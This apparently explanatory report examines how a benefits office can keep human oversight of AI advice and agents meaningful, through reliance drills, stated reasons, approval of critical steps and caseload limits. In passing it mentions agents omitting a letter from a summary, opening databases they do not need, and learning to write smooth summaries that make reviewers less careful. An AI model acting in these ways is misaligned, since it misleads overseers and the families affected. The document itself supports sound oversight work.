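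Explanations and similar aids often fail to make people's reliance on AI more appropriate. In a review of 22 papers, Raees and Papangelis found that these aids made reliance more appropriate in seven and less appropriate in five, with no clear effect in six. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as the citations did for the dermatology doctors. Explanations also do little to prevent errors of omission.

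### AI that asks questions

An AI can also raise objections or ask questions without giving a verdict. It might point out that two payslips carry different names and ask whether they belong to the same person. The officer then has no recommendation to approve and must make the decision herself.

Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People recognised flawed statements better when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it explained its verdict or gave no help. But the AI was always right, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions protect people when the AI is wrong.

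In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, along with an AI's plan and draft for each. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

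Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the work more demanding. Doing both exercises may have been worse than doing one. The same AI model wrote both the plans and the lists of possible assumptions, which suggests that an AI can help people find faults in its own work. However, Ghosh and colleagues counted people as over-reliant if they missed the error in a plan, and some of those people might have made the same mistake without AI.

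Questions take time to read, and if there are too many, officers will learn to ignore them, just as they learn to ignore fraud alerts after false alarms. Questions can also steer a decision, because an AI that questions only the evidence in a family's favour is implicitly recommending refusal.

### Reasons and approval at critical steps

AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, so the people supervising them face long plans and repeated requests for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that this supervision wears down the attention and skill it requires. One of their many proposals is that people state their reasons before approving something important. For example, the software would prompt them to answer "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or to say what evidence would change their mind.

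An officer who has to name the payslip that justifies a refusal must at least have looked for one. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this idea, but the experiment on writing plans gives it some support, because the question about assumptions is similar. Writing a reason is harder than picking an assumption from a list, though, so it probably takes longer.

They also worry about how careless approvals affect the AI, since developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals could produce agents that write smoother summaries and make the next reviewer even less careful. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

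Asking for reasons at every step would be exhausting, so someone has to decide which steps matter. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't need. It also recommends that approval requests be short and clear, and that organisations regularly audit whether the oversight works.

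In a benefits office, an AI agent could fetch tax records on its own but would need an officer's approval to send a refusal. But the officer may approve the refusal without knowing that the agent left a letter out of its summary.

IMDA's May 2026 update suggests that organisations can require a written justification for high-risk decisions. It also adds a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs permission to change them. Users can permanently approve certain commands for a project, and the software asks again if a later command looks suspicious. Permanent approval spares users many pointless clicks, but it also makes it easy to leave an approval in place without reconsidering it.

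The update lists a low override rate and very short response times as warning signs of rubber-stamping. Neither sign is enough by itself. For example, an officer who overrules the AI in exactly the 60 cases where only she is right has an override rate of 6%, and the office gets 960 of 1,000 cases right. If she instead overrules it in a random 60 of the 220 cases where they disagree, her override rate is still 6%, but the office gets only about 873 right.

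### Planted errors and reliance drills

Planting errors is a more direct way to find out whether people catch them. Rosco Hunter and colleagues (2024) proposed the *reliance drill*, which tests whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. Like a fire drill, it lets an organisation find a weakness before the weakness causes any damage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

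Planted errors might also keep people alert, judging by research on visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In 2007, Wolfe's team found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards.

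However, the volunteers had mostly become more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one. In the benefits office, the same change would lead officers to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. A drill should therefore include files in which the AI's answer looks odd but is right, and the office should count wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

Drills take little time, but they need safeguards. The office should plant errors only in copies of closed files, because a family could lose its benefit if an officer missed a planted error in a live case. Staff may also resent the tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate employees. Officers who expect that will try to work out which cases are drills instead of looking for errors.

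### Regular work without AI

Planted errors can reveal that an officer has lost a skill, but only practice will restore it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core abilities each job needs and give staff enough training and work experience to maintain those abilities. It warns that otherwise people may not know how to do critical work by hand when an agent breaks down.

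The colonoscopy studies didn't establish how quickly experienced people lose skill, and they didn't test scheduled practice. A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests which skills to practise. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even though they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but the result supports having benefits officers practise judging whole files, not just calculating incomes.

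Practice on live cases leads to more mistakes if the AI is more accurate than the officers. Suppose the office sets aside a tenth of its 320 daily applications for officers to decide alone. If the officers are right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, the office will make about three more mistakes a day. It can avoid some of these by comparing each officer's answer with the AI's before sending a letter, and reviewing the case when the answers differ.

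### Limits on caseload

None of these measures works if officers have 2.4 minutes per file. A limit of 32 files a day would give officers time to read each one properly. Managers can introduce it without new software, but the office would again need ten officers instead of four.

More time lets people check advice but doesn't guarantee that they will. Shaw and Nave's time limit didn't clearly make people more likely to follow bad advice. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer software alerts as they received more, especially repeated ones, but found no evidence that workload itself had an effect. An office should therefore reduce unnecessary requests as well as the number of files. Telling officers which of their decisions were wrong may also help, since payment and feedback together led Shaw and Nave's participants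 to reject more bad advice.

Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. A manager whose budget depends on closing files quickly should not decide how long officers may spend on them.

### Which steps toward dependence these measures interrupt

The table compares the measures with the steps by which a benefits office could come to depend on its software.

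| Step toward dependence | Measures that can interrupt it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept advice because checking takes longer | Explanations that are quick to check, first answers, stated reasons | Facts the software never showed |
| They check less after months of good advice | Planted errors, questions, feedback | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Managers raise the quota | Caseload limits | Managers can lift a limit they set themselves |
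| Officers lose practice | First answers, work without AI | Rare cases that don't come up in practice |
| Recruits never learn | Work without AI, with an experienced officer | Too few experienced officers to teach them |
| The office gives up the staff, records and procedures it would need without AI | None directly | An alert officer can't replace six missing colleagues |

These measures also don't make anyone ask whether the office should still use the AI so much. An officer can give good reasons for each approval even if the office should have ended the whole process years ago. The people who approve and renew uses of AI, such as the expert screening group, are responsible for deciding whether that use should continue and how much.

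Organisations may also relax their controls as they gain confidence in a system. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, an executive at the technology company Cognizant says the company lets agents do more by themselves as it comes to trust them. This is sensible if tests show that human approval no longer prevents mistakes, but a lack of complaints is not enough evidence.

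### Friction, routine and delay

Many people dislike extra steps. An expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says users typically abandon demanding systems in routine work, although professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate them. In the 2021 experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice, but didn't trust them significantly less or find them significantly harder or less appealing to use. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants in the writing experiment thought the "what if" question was more helpful, but the question about assumptions worked better. An office should listen to complaints about wasted time, but popularity is a poor test of whether a measure works.

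The objection that extra steps become routine themselves is harder to answer. An officer can glance at the file and type "grant" as her first answer, paste the same reason into every approval, or even have a chatbot write her reasons. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither shows what happens after a year. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgment at the time, so they keep working when that judgment declines. That is a good reason to combine forcing with drills, which can reveal when the forcing has stopped working.

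People may also adapt without help, as many did in learning when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Drills can also help settle this, and if officers catch planted errors equally well without a forcing step, the office should drop the step.

Delay does the most harm to people outside the office. Suppose officers spend 15 minutes on a first answer for every file and another 5 comparing it with the AI's. Each can finish 24 files a day, so ten officers finish 240 of the 320 that arrive. After four weeks, 1,600 households are waiting, many of them entitled to the money. The office should therefore spend its officers' time on the cases where an error would do the most damage.

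### A procedure for the benefits office

Suppose the software would grant 224 of the 320 daily applications and refuse 96. The office has eight officers and follows these steps:

1. The software gathers the documents and records its own answer to every application, which officers can't see yet.
2. An officer judges first in all 96 cases the software would refuse and in 32 random cases it would grant. She works from the original documents, then records her answer and the fact it depends on. The random cases make it less obvious what the software thinks, though three in four of these files are still ones it would refuse.
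3. In the other 192 cases, an officer sees the recommendation to grant, with a link to the evidence for each important fact. If she has doubts, she passes the file to a colleague.
4. A second officer looks at every case in which the first officer and the software disagree. He sees both answers without knowing whose is whose, reads the file and names the document or rule that settles the matter.
5. No refusal goes out until an officer has approved it. If nobody is available, the refusal waits, and families in urgent need receive a provisional payment.

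New officers spend their first months on step 2, with an experienced colleague reviewing their answers. Each month, someone outside the office's management adds 40 altered copies of closed files to step 3. Half contain a mistake by the software, and half contain an answer that looks odd but is right. Officers get the results the same day, and managers see only the totals.

If officers and the software disagree in 22% of the cases in step 2, about 28 files a day need a second look. An average officer then has 16 first judgments, 24 quick checks and three or four second looks a day. These take just under seven hours, which leaves about an hour for training, feedback and difficult cases. The office uses eight officers, compared with ten without AI and four if each handled 96 files a day. The extra officers also help if the software fails. Eight officers can read 256 files a day, so the backlog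 grows by 64 a day, compared with 192 if there were only four.

The office measures five things each month:

| Measure | How the office gets it | What prompts a change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions after a second look | Experts from another office judge 100 random disagreements | The second officers are right less often than the software |
| Officers' ability without AI | The same experts judge 100 random first answers | Accuracy falls clearly below its starting level |
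| Response to planted files | Errors caught and good advice wrongly rejected | Officers miss more errors or reject more good advice |
| Waiting time | Days from application to decision | Families wait longer than they did before the AI |
| Successful appeals | Appeals that families win, sorted by type of case | One type of case starts to stand out |

To beat the software, the second officers must be right in more than 73% of disagreements. With one month's 100 cases, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so one bad month proves little. After six months, the margin is less than four points. If the second officers still do worse than the software, the office should let them overrule it only when they can point to something it missed or misread, or when the law leaves the choice to human discretion.

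Nobody has tried this procedure, so the office should begin with a random tenth of its applications. It can then compare errors, costs and waiting times with those for the rest before deciding whether to extend the procedure.
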